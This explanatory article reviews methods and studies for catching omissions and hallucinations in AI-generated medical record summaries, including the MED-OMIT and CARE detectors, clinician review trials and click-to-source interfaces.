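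MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method of this kind. It lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient and finds those missing from the summary of the patient's history. It then uses a language model to simulate a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and weighs each missing fact by its estimated importance to that list. If a patient has chest pain, MED-OMIT would give great weight to pain that spreads to the left arm. It would give little to a penicillin allergy, which does not help explain the pain but could make treatment dangerous.

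CARE, the detector that Bedi and colleagues developed, scores the importance of each source sentence without tying it to a diagnosis. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence five times as essential, relevant or not relevant, and five times as covered, partly covered or omitted in the summary. The software converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages each set of five. If GPT-5-mini rates the sentence about the invented patient's lung nodule as essential four times and relevant once, its importance score is 0.9. CARE flags a sentence if this score and a similar score for its absence from the summary both reach their thresholds.

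The hospital chooses what share of omissions the software may miss on average, which was 15% in the main tests. CARE then uses sample documents to set both thresholds so that the average stays within this limit, with 95% confidence. GPT-5 labels the omissions in those samples, using a human-written summary as a guide to what is important. CARE's guarantee may therefore not cover incidental nodules if clinicians usually leave them out of their summaries.

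Bedi and colleagues used the same summariser, Llama-3.3-70B, for every type of document, so their results are useful for comparing radiology reports with longer records. The table gives averages per document, with lengths in sentences and error rates per sentence.

| Source | Source length | Compression ratio | Hallucinations | Omissions | Source sentences flagged by CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
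| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 1.6 | 6.6% | 9.3% | 26% |
| Consultation transcript | 52 | 1.8 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 29% |
| Discharge summary without its hospital course | 115 | 6.7 | 6.1% | 48.6% | 62% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 10.0 | 8.5% | 61.0% | 66% |

The hallucination rate was similar for short reports and whole hospital stays, but the omission rate was more than six times as high for the stays. Some of the difference is due to compression, since a 36-sentence summary cannot keep everything of value in 359 sentences. Repetition also inflates the count, because one missing fact can appear in several source sentences. Consultation transcripts were much closer to chest X-rays than to hospital stays, which is another reason to expect judges to find chart summaries harder than the notes Fox and colleagues tested.

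CARE also becomes less useful as the source gets longer. For the hospital stays it flagged 236 of 359 sentences, so a doctor would have to read about two-thirds of the source. The limit of 15% applies to the average document, and in 56–94% of long documents CARE left at least one omission unflagged. Checking one hospital stay cost about $0.87.

Judges of chart summaries can also miss errors that are present in the text. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) used two small open models to judge summaries of 30 patients' records. Experts had marked nine hallucinations, and each model found two. Larger models would probably have found more, but hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company may have only small ones available.

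### How many omissions people catch

Published detection rates for human reviewers vary with the task and with whether they can see the source.

| Study | What was missing | Source available | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues (2025) | Facts in AI-drafted replies to patients | No | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | Facts in AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays | Yes | 50.4% |
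| Shen and colleagues (2026) | Words in radiology reports | Not needed | 61.8% on average |

Biro and colleagues planted factual errors and harmful omissions in draft replies to patients' messages. Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate, which suggests that reviewers in general do not share the judges' particular weakness at catching omissions. The evidence is thin, however. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt inadequately with the errors, which is consistent with a group of about 20 physicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that most physicians did not correct the errors in the drafts.

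The 50.4% rate comes from a small trial of CARE in which three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, 38 without CARE's flags and 37 with them. In each review, they highlighted important facts missing from a summary and then edited it.

| Share of omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
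| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The increase in omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and they highlighted only about half of those CARE flagged. In an automated check, editing removed a similar share of omissions with and without the flags. The trial therefore shows that CARE can point out more omissions to a reviewer, but not that the finished summaries were more complete.

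Even 50.4% is probably too high for ordinary work, because these clinicians knew they were looking for missing facts and their sources averaged 52 or 115 sentences. A doctor on a shift has other things to do and often a much longer chart to read.

The radiology task was easier because the reports contained clues to the missing words. If a report's findings say "There is evidence of pneumothorax" and its impression says "No pneumothorax", a careful reader will suspect that the word "no" is missing from the findings, even without looking at the scan. But if a radiologist never mentions a nodule, the rest of the report still makes sense. Shen and colleagues tested twelve readers, whose individual detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so readers often overlooked missing words even when the report contained clues.

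*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint, reports an October 2026 trial in which doctors caught some types of error more often than others in routine use. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children at a children's emergency department to discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model, and analysed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

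An unsupported statement may surprise a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is easier to overlook, because it is a real medical term where the doctor expects one. An omission should be harder still to notice, but Yesil gives no omission figures from the trial. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the raters considered seriously consequential. Parents' and carers' understanding was no better or worse with the AI drafts.

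Automation bias could explain some of the missed abbreviations, but the trial did not test whether doctors would have caught more of them in a colleague's draft.

### Links from a summary to its source

Some products link statements in a summary to the notes behind them, as the drafts at NYU Langone do. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a more precise version. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note and highlights the sentence closest in meaning. It marks the summary sentence as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70.

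Forty-six clinicians, including medical students, tried the tool on two invented charts between November 2023 and January 2024. They gave it an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100, and some said it saved them from scrolling through a whole note. But the study did not measure whether the links helped anyone find an error. All three authors have a financial stake in the company that makes the tool.

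The interface highlights only one source sentence for each summary sentence, so clicking "takes apixaban" in the invented patient's summary would probably show an outdated, copied entry instead of the cardiologist's correction.

Links also cannot lead a doctor to the nodule if the summary leaves it out, because there is no sentence to click. To reveal an omission, software has to mark the source. CARE does this by highlighting source sentences that it rates as important and missing from the summary. A doctor could then notice the nodule without knowing to look for it, unless the software had also highlighted most of the chart.
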